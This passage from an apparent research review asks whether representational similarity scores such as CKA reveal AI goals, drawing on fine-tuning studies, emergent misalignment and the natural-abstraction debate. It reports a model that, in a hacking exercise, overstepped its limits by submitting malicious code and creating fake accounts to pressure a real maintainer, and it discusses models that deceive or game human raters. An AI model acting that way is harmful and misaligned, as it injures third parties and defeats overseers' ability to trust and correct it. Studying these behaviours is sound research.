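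The distances between outcomes would still match for the victim and the fraudster if a researcher recorded enough layers to capture the score, which a real network has to compute somewhere. With the score as a third feature, paying becomes (3, 0, −3) for the victim and (3, 0, 3) for the fraudster, but reversing the sign of one feature is a reflection, which preserves all distances. An encoding model would also miss the reversal, because its regression can give the score a negative weight.

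The argument shows that two systems can have opposite goals and still get a perfect score, but not how often this happens. Trained networks may not divide so neatly into features and weights, and a system's goals may influence which features it learns. For example, an experienced fraudster probably distinguishes more kinds of excuse than most victims do.

### A goal too small to register

Even when a goal does leave a trace in the representation, the trace may be too small to notice. Suppose one system represents its inputs along 100 independent directions of equal strength, and a second system has the same 100 plus one more that encodes its goal. The shared directions contribute 100 to the numerator of linear CKA, and the norms in the denominator are √100 and √101, so

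CKA = 100 / √(100 × 101) ≈ 0.995.

If each system has a 101st direction, and these two directions encode unrelated goals, CKA is 100/101, or 0.990. Trained language models had an average CKA of only 0.61 with one another in Usama and Chang's study, so ordinary differences between models would easily hide a gap of 0.01.

A goal that strongly affects activity would lower the CKA score. If the extra direction in the first example had three times the standard deviation of each of the others, its variance would be 9 times as large. CKA depends on squared variances, so the score would fall to 100/√(100 × 181), or about 0.74. But on inputs unrelated to the goal, the extra direction barely varies and CKA returns to about 1. Photographs of cups and dogs are probably inputs of this kind.

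### Fine-tuning that changes behaviour

Fine-tuning allows a direct test because researchers can compare the same model before and after its behaviour changes. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on 10,000 worked solutions to mathematics, coding and general reasoning problems. The solutions contained nothing harmful, yet both models fulfilled harmful requests about twice as often after training.

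| | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled, before and after | 10%, 20% | 13%, 25% |
| Accuracy of a classifier that separates harmful from harmless prompts, before and after | 98%, 98% | 98%, 99% |
| CKA between the original and tuned model, selected middle-to-late layer | 0.82 on harmful prompts, 0.92 on harmless | 0.78 on harmful prompts, 0.85 on harmless |
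| The same, last layer | 0.46 on harmful prompts, 0.47 on harmless | 0.67 on harmful prompts, 0.58 on harmless |

The selected layers are those where training changed the representations of harmful prompts the most relative to those of harmless prompts, so CKA detected something specific to safety there. In the last layer, it detected a large change, but the change was about equal for both kinds of prompt in the smaller model and larger for harmless prompts in the other model. A single score from that layer would mostly reflect other effects of the training, such as learning to write long solutions.

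The classifier could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones using the tuned models' activity, but a second classifier could no longer predict which harmful requests a model would refuse. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognise harm but no longer act on it. This conclusion is too strong, because the models still refused at least three-quarters of the requests, and harmful requests are easy to separate from ordinary instructions by topic and wording. The smaller model's accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell from 69 to 58 percent, so it may have lost some knowledge. A model trained on long solutions may also settle on its answer after the point where the researchers measured its activity.

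Their intervention is better evidence. They found the direction that separates a model's activity after a standard refusal from its activity after compliance with the same request. Fine-tuning had moved the 7-billion-parameter model away from refusal along this direction. When they repeated the training with a penalty on that movement in five layers, the model fulfilled 11 percent of harmful requests instead of 25, and its reasoning scores did not suffer. Penalising movement along one direction out of 3,584 in each of those layers therefore had a large effect on behaviour. The smaller model's rate fell only from 20 to 19 percent until they penalised more layers. The original problem did not appear in the Gemma and Ministral models they tried, or in a larger Qwen model.

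The size of a representational change is also a poor guide to its content. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of a small Gemma model on different tasks, using 2,000 examples for each. In a late layer, activity before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.980 for the copy that learned to refuse harmful requests and 0.968 for the copy that learned school mathematics. When Chopra rewrote the activity as sparse features, using an autoencoder trained on the original model, the similarities fell to 0.707 and 0.708, which indicates much more change but almost the same amount for both tasks. The raw figures probably overstate the similarity, because cosine similarity, unlike CKA, does not subtract the average response that different inputs share.

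### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful examples in one domain (the best-known are code with undisclosed security flaws) also behaves badly in unrelated ones. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, whose score on a test of deception rose by 23 percentage points.

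Several studies locate the change in a small part of the representation. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a single direction detected the effect of insecure-code training in a Qwen model with 99.6 percent accuracy. For the same training on secure code, accuracy was 50 percent, which is chance. However, the study measured how often models produced code in reply to prompts unrelated to coding, which is hardly a change of goals.

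*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared a misaligned model with two earlier versions of itself, one from before instruction tuning and one from after. Along the direction that instruction tuning had added, the misaligned model resembled the tuned version in early layers but drifted back toward the untuned one in deeper layers. This drift looks like a loss of earlier safety training, but its location is not specific to misalignment. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) used CKA to compare models before and after fine-tuning on ordinary tasks and also found the largest changes in later layers.

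Contrary evidence comes from *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. It found that their representations drifted back and forth regardless of whether their behaviour was becoming more or less aligned. The behaviour was also very sensitive to superficial properties of the training data. Some reports of emergent misalignment may therefore not describe a stable change in the model.

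Reward models, which score other models' answers, provide the most direct test of the formal argument because their last step is the w·φ(x) described above. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) examined misaligned reward models and found that the fine-tuning that made them misaligned had changed the features but hardly changed w. Before fine-tuning, the average activity had a cosine similarity with w of 0.21 for sound answers and −0.05 for harmful ones. In the version fine-tuned on medical data, the figures were about 0 for sound answers and 0.02 for harmful ones, so harmful answers now scored slightly higher.

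This counts against the simple picture in which goals differ only in the weights. But similarity measures still cannot serve as a test of goals, because reflecting all the features along the direction of w reverses every answer's score while leaving w and every distance between inputs unchanged. The real change was not a pure reflection, since activity for different answers also became more nearly parallel. However, this also happened in a control version, where sound answers still scored higher. The position of the answers relative to w revealed the misalignment, and researchers could compare it across the two versions because both came from the same model.

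### Saying that an action is harmful and doing it anyway

Apart from GPT-4o, which is old, all of these models are small compared with the best systems of 2026. In July 2026, a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, attempted a hacking exercise for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with internet access on and its cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

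In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulation. They took the model's summary of its work so far and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task. When asked, Mythos 5 usually answered, after about four additions, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When left to carry on, it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

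Six of the seven models the researchers tested often attacked in situations where the models said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior.

This evidence is behavioural, because nobody compared the model's internal activity in the two conditions. It fits the idea that a system can have a concept of harm that does not govern what it does. But during the attacks, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds such as the presence of an instruction file for an AI assistant, that the maintainer was part of the simulation. The model may therefore have represented the same person differently while attacking and while answering questions. If so, the difference between its answers and its actions would not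 show that shared representations can accompany different goals. The replays were in fact simulations, and a model that suspected this could attack without expecting to hurt anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from this experiment for that reason.

A milder gap appears when models give ordinary advice. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked four models which of ten basic values they would encourage in a dilemma, then checked which values their advice to the user supported. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.48, compared with about 0.30 for random labels. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering lowered the score for three of the four. Some of the shortfall is measurement error, since the program that detected values in the advice agreed only fairly well with human annotators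 (κ ≈ 0.62).

### Representations of values

Similarity scores may be more informative about goals if the inputs involve values. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied how training a model on one value affects its other values. They cite a study in which training models to be more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

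Researchers took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its models. For each value, they computed a direction by subtracting a model's average activity on answers that oppose the value from its average activity on answers that support it. They then trained copies of four models on 49 of the values, one value per copy, and tested the copies on thousands of scenarios in which two values conflict. The more similar two values' directions were, the more training on one value tended to raise adherence to the other, with a correlation of 0.45. The highest correlation any symmetric similarity score could have reached was about 0.89. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave a correlation of only 0.05. Comparing the text of the example answers, without looking inside the model, worked much better than comparing descriptions but not as well as comparing directions, so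 part of the gain came from using examples.

Representations before training can therefore help predict how training will change a model's values, which is more than one might expect from the formal argument. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also found that a model's internal activity on test prompts before harmful fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to those prompts would be afterwards.

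Neither result shows that two models with similar maps of values hold the same values, because a map shows which values go together but not how a model ranks them. Liu and colleagues found that the maps of different models were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.84. Suppose we reversed all 66 directions in one model, so that its activity for supporting each value looked like the other model's activity for opposing it. The angles between the directions would stay the same, and so would the map.

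People with opposite priorities can share the same structure of values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz described this structure as a circle of ten basic values, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones, such as power and concern for others, on opposite sides. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told seven language models to imagine being a person who greatly values power, tradition, or another of the ten, and gave them a standard values questionnaire. The combined answers from all ten prompts produced a map that matched the human one with a score of about 0.8. Yet the same model expressed very different views on politics and ethics depending on the prompt. Because the models were playing roles, their answers show a human-like structure in what they can express but are weak evidence of what they would pursue without the prompt.

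### Similar models working together

Another reply is that similarity between two models does relate to how they behave together. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open language models on four cooperation games and four creative tasks, using all 276 possible pairs, including each model with itself. Pairs with higher CKA cooperated more and produced less novel writing, even after the researchers controlled for model size and differences in performance. In a game where one player guesses a secret word from the other's one-word hint, the most similar pairs guessed about 66 percent more words correctly than the least similar.

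Success in that game requires mutual understanding, and the instructions already give both players the same aim. The public goods game comes closer to testing goals. Each player can put money into a pot, which grows by 30 percent and is then split equally between the two. A contributed dollar returns only 65 cents to the person who gave it, so a selfish player contributes nothing, although both gain if both contribute.

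Even here, the most likely explanation is that the models read the situation in a similar way. Representational similarity was most strongly related to cooperation in the models' early layers, and Potter and colleagues suspect that a shared grasp of words and meanings explains this. Models from the same family also tended to have more similar representations, and their common training may have given them similar habits of play. The study supports using similarity to predict how well two models will coordinate, but not what they will coordinate on, which could be something their users do not want.

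### Shared concepts as a condition for learning values

There is a stronger case that similar representations help a system learn human values. Rane and colleagues give the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know it is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers fast food.

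They also prove a limit on how costly this kind of mistake can be. If T describes what actions really do and T̃ what the person thinks they do, then ignoring the difference changes the learner's total reward by at most

γR / (1 − γ)² × (the largest difference between T and T̃),

where R is the largest possible reward per step and γ is the factor by which each further step counts for less. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, a difference of only 0.1 allows a loss of up to 9, when the most anyone can earn is 10. In simulated mazes modelled on Alice's problem, a system that inferred only rewards was confidently wrong about which goal the walker preferred. A system that also inferred what the walker understood got it right, even though the walker reached the preferred goal in only one maze out of three. The judgments of 100 people who watched the same routes were closer to those of the second system.

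A system probably needs to know which concepts people use to infer what they want from what they do, but it can infer a preference without adopting it. An observer who works out that Alice loves a bakery could show her the way in, or could lock the building and sell her fast food instead.

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn and Sucholutsky, 2023) tested whether human-like concepts also make values easier to learn. Agents repeatedly chose among actions described in words and received rewards based on human judgments of the chosen action. Across ten aspects of value, including honesty and fairness, agents whose similarity judgments about actions were closer to people's made safer choices while learning and generalised better to new actions. This is probably because an agent that groups actions as people do can apply what it learns about one action to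 similar ones.

The representation does make learning easier, but the researchers supplied the human judgments through the reward. Multiplying every rating by −1 reverses which actions score well, yet actions that people rated alike still have similar ratings. The same representation should therefore make it just as easy to learn to do what people condemn.

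## What researchers conclude about shared concepts and AI safety

Safety researchers disagree about whether advanced AI systems will share human concepts and how much it would help if they did. They argue mostly in essays and forum posts that rarely cite similarity scores, even where a measurement could help decide between their views.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An abstraction is a short summary of something complicated. In AISafety.info's example, to throw a rock at someone you need to know how hard and heavy the rock is, but not its chemical composition. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the structure of the world leads very different minds to nearly the same summaries.

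The standard example is a box of gas. Each collision between molecules amplifies any uncertainty about how they are moving. After a short time, only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box still help predict what the gas will do. According to *The Plan* (2025), by the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, this is a property of the gas and would hold for a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

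In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth split the hypothesis into three claims and proposed a kind of experiment for each. The last column compares them with the evidence so far.

| Claim | Proposed experiment | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A short summary captures everything about a system that matters far away from it | Simulate a realistic system in detail and measure how much information reaches distant parts | A theoretical case for simple systems such as a gas |
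| People use these summaries as their everyday concepts | Check whether the summaries from the simulation match things that people recognise | Similarity judgments show which concepts people use, but not whether physics favours them |
| Many kinds of mind learn the same summaries | Train different networks in a simulated world with known abstractions, then look for those abstractions inside | Models partly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but nearly all of them learned from human records |

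Similarity scores are therefore relevant mainly to the third claim. Even there, researchers compute them without knowing in advance what the right abstractions are, and that knowledge is what would make Wentworth's experiment informative.

*Natural Latents* (2025), also by Wentworth and Lorell, makes part of the hypothesis precise. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, such as the two halves of the box. A variable Λ is a natural latent if we can work it out from either part alone, and if, once we know it, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In the exact case, the first condition means that

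Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

for some functions f₁ and f₂. Suppose two cards each show two coin flips, with the first flip the same on both cards and the second flip separate. The shared flip is a natural latent, because either card reveals it and nothing else connects the cards.

Many pairs of variables have no exact natural latent. If one coin matches another only 90 percent of the time, the only thing we can determine with certainty from either coin alone is a constant, which does not explain why the coins tend to match. Approximate natural latents are more common. If each coin in two groups of 100 copies a hidden coin with 90 percent accuracy, a majority vote in either group will almost always reveal how the hidden coin landed.

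The two conditions guarantee that observers who make the same predictions but have different internal models can translate the latent from one model to the other. This doesn't establish whether harm or honesty meets the conditions, and the simplest version of the guarantee doesn't cover an AI that predicts the world much better than people do.

Leon Lang, Erik Jenner and Lawrence Chan reviewed this research in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), formalising several of the proofs and criticising the programme's progress and relevance to alignment. Wentworth has accepted that he relied on intuitions from physics when he assumed the summaries would be short. By the end of 2025, he and Lorell still described the study of how networks represent natural abstractions as wide open.

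### From learning values to acting on them

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth considered whether training might produce an aligned AI without any special technique, and gave this about a 10 percent chance.

Wentworth first distinguishes between containing human values and being able to point to them. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain everything there is to know about their values, but nobody could pick the values out of it. Likewise, nobody could pick the concept of a tree out of a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet neural networks often represent "tree" with a single unit or direction, presumably because they cannot track every molecule and need summaries. Wentworth estimated about a 70 percent chance that networks trained for prediction would represent human values in a similarly simple way. He later became more confident (85 percent or more)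 that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but less sure that values themselves are, partly because they differ so much between cultures.

The next step is much harder. Developers train the system on data such as ratings of its answers, but any such data are only a proxy for what people want. Wentworth hoped that a system that already had a concept of human values would use it as a convenient way to predict the ratings. For this to work, the ratings must be accurate enough for the concept to help predict them, but too noisy for the system to predict them better by modelling the raters.

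Suppose raters judge answers correctly 95 percent of the time. A system that aims for truth will match 95 percent of the ratings, and it can't improve on that if the raters' mistakes are random. But if raters reliably fall for confident writing, a system that models the raters can match nearly all of the ratings, and further training will push it toward pleasing them. Wentworth doubted that a suitable range of data quality exists. He gave this step a 10 to 20 percent chance if the first succeeded, which implies 7 to 14 percent for both. The failure he most expected was deception, meaning that developers would keep whichever systems appeared to work. He halved his overall estimate for the long term because people would have to rely on the AI to align its successors without knowing whether it was aligned itself.

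The first step now has some support from Liu and colleagues, who found value directions in four language models that helped predict how training on one value would affect another. This would be surprising if the models had no usable representation of values. To test the second step directly, researchers could train a model on ratings with known, systematic mistakes, then check it on new cases where the raters would be wrong. Similarity scores cannot replace that test, because a model can keep its concept of truth while learning to give answers the raters prefer.

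By 2024, Wentworth did not expect ordinary training to reliably point an AI in any intended direction. He and Lorell now hope to find a suitable concept inside a model and redirect the model's search process toward it.

### The case for alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the opposite view in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Item 33, which *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* quotes in full, describes AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He gave GPT-3 as an example and expected its thoughts to make little sense to people even if they could read them.

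Wentworth thinks it would be reasonable to put the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent if this were true. An AI that could not represent what human words mean could not follow instructions faithfully, and an AI that wanted to keep "humans" around might replace us with something that took fewer resources to maintain and fitted its own version of the concept. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10 to 20 percent.

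Yudkowsky's 2024 reply was more moderate than item 33. He said it wouldn't surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects concepts about possible actions to differ more between AIs and humans, and what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings, to differ most. "Easy to understand" is an example, because an AI with no sense of effort may lack that concept. He considers human values heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. A commenter on *The Plan* makes a similar objection about love and humour.

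This version is easier to test because it implies that models should agree with people most on physical concepts, less on actions, and least on reflective concepts. The word ratings collected by Xu, Peng and colleagues only partly fit this pattern. GPT-4 did worse on bodily actions than on scales unrelated to senses or actions. But it did well at rating how pleasant a word is, even though the discussion under Wentworth's essay lists "appealing" as a typical reflective concept. However, a model can learn from text which words people find pleasant, so predicting those ratings does not show that it uses the same concept in its own decisions.

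In further support of shared concepts, another commenter argued that a system that predicts human behaviour well will probably represent human values fairly explicitly, because both depend on what goes on inside people. For example, knowing the right answer helps someone predict students' mistakes in mathematics. The commenter did not expect this to make the AI's own values resemble ours, but thought that researchers might be able to extract a description of human values from the system.

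Yudkowsky accepts much of this. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares agree that human data make human concepts more prominent in AI systems but add that "this doesn't help much". They expect an AI's drives to come from a complicated mix of internal forces that may involve human concepts without matching what people mean by them. In 2024, Yudkowsky had already guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about whether training could aim an AI at a chosen goal, and Wentworth replied that they probably agreed on that. The extreme claim about alien concepts therefore matters less to Yudkowsky's pessimism than item 33 suggests.

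Critics of Eliezer Yudkowsky think shared concepts matter more than he allows. Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, argues that AI systems will occupy a small part of the space of possible minds, near humans, partly because they learn from human text. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, compares training with natural selection. Evolution could not have made people care directly about spreading their genes, because people had no concept of genes until recently. In his view, language models learn what honesty and helpfulness mean early in training, so later training can build on those concepts. Carlsmith grants that a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it, but thinks learning the concept early makes it more likely to shape the model's motives.

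He also cites the many features inside current models that people can recognise, but warns of serious selection effects, because researchers tend to notice and publish the features they can name. A fairer count would sample features at random and record how often people could describe one well enough to predict when it will be active. The similarity studies are less prone to this problem, as researchers choose the inputs before they know what the model does with them. Their results count against the strong claim that nothing translates, since many image networks need only a linear transformation to come near the noise ceiling for human similarity judgments. But almost all of that evidence concerns physical objects, where Yudkowsky now expects some overlap.

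### Real convergence that may not last

The convergent abstraction hypothesis, a more modest proposal from 2026, is that learners develop similar concepts when they face similar data and pressures. It draws on convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast, but that shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid evolved a different solution. Similarly, a concept might appear in every current AI model but depend on something those models happen to share, such as human photographs or a particular design. The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis makes much the same claim about brains and networks.

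Such agreement can break down in image classifiers. A network and a person may both identify an apple in almost any ordinary photograph, but a change too small for the person to notice can make the network classify it as a toaster with high confidence. The concepts became more human-like only after Fort and colleagues changed the training method so that classifiers gave consistent answers at several image resolutions. Attempts to fool these classifiers tended to produce changes that made sense to people. For example, to make an elephant pass for a dinosaur, the attack coloured it green and added spikes.

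A high similarity score cannot distinguish this hypothesis from the natural abstraction hypothesis, because both predict it. More useful experiments change the training conditions and measure how much similarity remains. In existing experiments, similarity has changed a good deal. Networks with the same architecture but different training objectives agree with people to different degrees, and DINOv3 matched the brain less well when trained on satellite or microscope images than on everyday photographs. These results favour the convergent version so far, at least for vision. There is hardly any such evidence for moral concepts. If a model's concept of goodness agrees with ours only under current training, it could diverge from ours once people rely on it heavily or train the model much harder.

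Another objection, based on the philosophy of physics, is that although models converge, this alone would not make alignment tractable. Physics uses different concepts at different scales, and the theories do not always fit together smoothly. For instance, rays describe light well when wavelengths are tiny, but near the bright lines where rays focus, neither the ray picture nor a simple wave picture is enough. The objection also includes the earlier doubt about human data, that models may be converging only on the world as people record it.

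The objection also extends to the gas example, because entropy depends on how finely an observer divides up the possible states. This seems less damaging than it sounds, because Wentworth's summary consists of energy, volume and the number of molecules, which don't depend on that choice. The objection is stronger for concepts such as harm, where no conservation law determines the right summary.

Networks that learned from very different scales and still developed the same high-level concepts would be evidence against this view. DINOv3's gains on microscope images are slight evidence of this kind, though they might come from edges and other simple patterns that occur at every scale. If the objection is right, people can still use shared concepts, but only while developers keep training on human data. Even permanent convergence would not determine what a system does with its concepts, as the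 example of the fraudster and the victim showed.

### Finding a human concept inside a model

In this debate, an ontology is the set of concepts a system uses to divide up the world. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what in a model corresponds to a human concept, given that the model's own concepts may differ. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024), from the University of Chicago, uses the term for the related problem of giving a system a chosen ontology. It gives the example of a system restricted to the concepts of fundamental physics, which would find it harder to understand and manipulate people.

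How hard the problem is depends on how the two sets of concepts overlap. If a hospital wants a monitoring system to leave sleeping patients alone, and the system has separate concepts for light sleep, deep sleep and dreaming, then "asleep" means any of the three. Yudkowsky imagines something similar for "easy to understand", which an AI might replace with seven categories for different ways of working things out. The human concept can still be described using the AI's concepts, but the description is longer, and the longer it is, the more precisely someone has to specify it.

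If the system instead has one concept that covers both sleeping and unconscious patients, it lacks the distinction, and searching the system won't find it. The human and machine concepts may also only partly overlap. For example, the system's nearest concept to "sleeping" may be "lying still with eyes closed", which includes most sleeping patients and some unconscious ones but excludes restless sleepers.

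Researchers usually look for a concept by labelling examples and training a classifier on the model's activity. If the examples came from a hospital ward where all the sleeping patients lay still and all the waking ones moved, the classifier could be perfectly accurate, but researchers would not know whether it had found sleep or stillness. The classifier that separated harmful from harmless prompts in Zhu and colleagues' study had the same ambiguity, because the two sets of prompts also differed in topic and wording. Researchers can resolve the ambiguity by collecting examples that fit one candidate concept but not the other. This is feasible for sleep but harder for a concept like harm, because people may not think of the relevant cases and may disagree about them when they do.

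Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* also argues that nobody knows what kind of mathematical object human values would be inside a network, so researchers might fail to recognise them even after finding them. AISafety.info is more hopeful about simpler targets and cites activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. Steering can show that a direction affects behaviour, but not that it matches the human concept in untested situations.

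### From average similarity to rare cases

Partial overlap matters most when the disagreements fall on rare, high-stakes inputs, which have little effect on an average. Suppose a model arranges 990 ordinary inputs exactly as people do but places 10 dangerous ones at random. Only 9,945 of the 499,500 pairs of inputs, or 2 percent, include a dangerous one, so an RSA score would stay close to 1. Scoring the dangerous inputs separately would reveal the problem, but only if the test included enough of them. A tester would need to see about 3,000 independent dangerous inputs without an error to be 95 percent confident that a system errs on fewer than one in 1,000.

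Rare disagreements between a system's concepts and human ones are more likely to matter when the system chooses its own actions. If it wrongly classes one plan in 1,000 as harmless and considers 5,000 plans, the chance of at least one such mistake is more than 99 percent. If harmful plans also tend to work better, perhaps because they ignore a constraint, the system will tend to pick one that it has misclassified. People find images that fool classifiers in a similar way, by searching for inputs that the classifier labels differently from humans.

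Carlsmith answers that a safe AI needs to follow instructions and refuse to deceive people or seize power, and that its concepts only have to work on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, not survive unlimited optimisation. Image classifiers are reliable enough for many practical uses even though an attacker can fool them. He also thinks current models extend good behaviour to unfamiliar situations fairly well. But he accepts that a system may look for harmful strategies that its rules fail to exclude, and that strange concepts make its behaviour harder to predict. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on systems that are smarter than people and have alien drives.

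The available measurements give little reason to trust an average alignment score. Which vision models made the most human-like mistakes depended on whether the image distortions were mild or severe. Agreement between vision and language models on the ten nearest neighbours almost disappeared in a very large collection, where finer distinctions matter. Neither result involves danger, so they are evidence against relying on averages in general but don't show how often doing so would fail where safety is at stake.

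The Mythos 5 incident did involve real stakes, and the model misbehaved far too often to meet even Carlsmith's standard, although its cybersecurity safeguards were off. In the later simulations, the model usually recognised the harm when researchers asked about it, so a closer match between its concept of harm and ours might not have prevented the attack.
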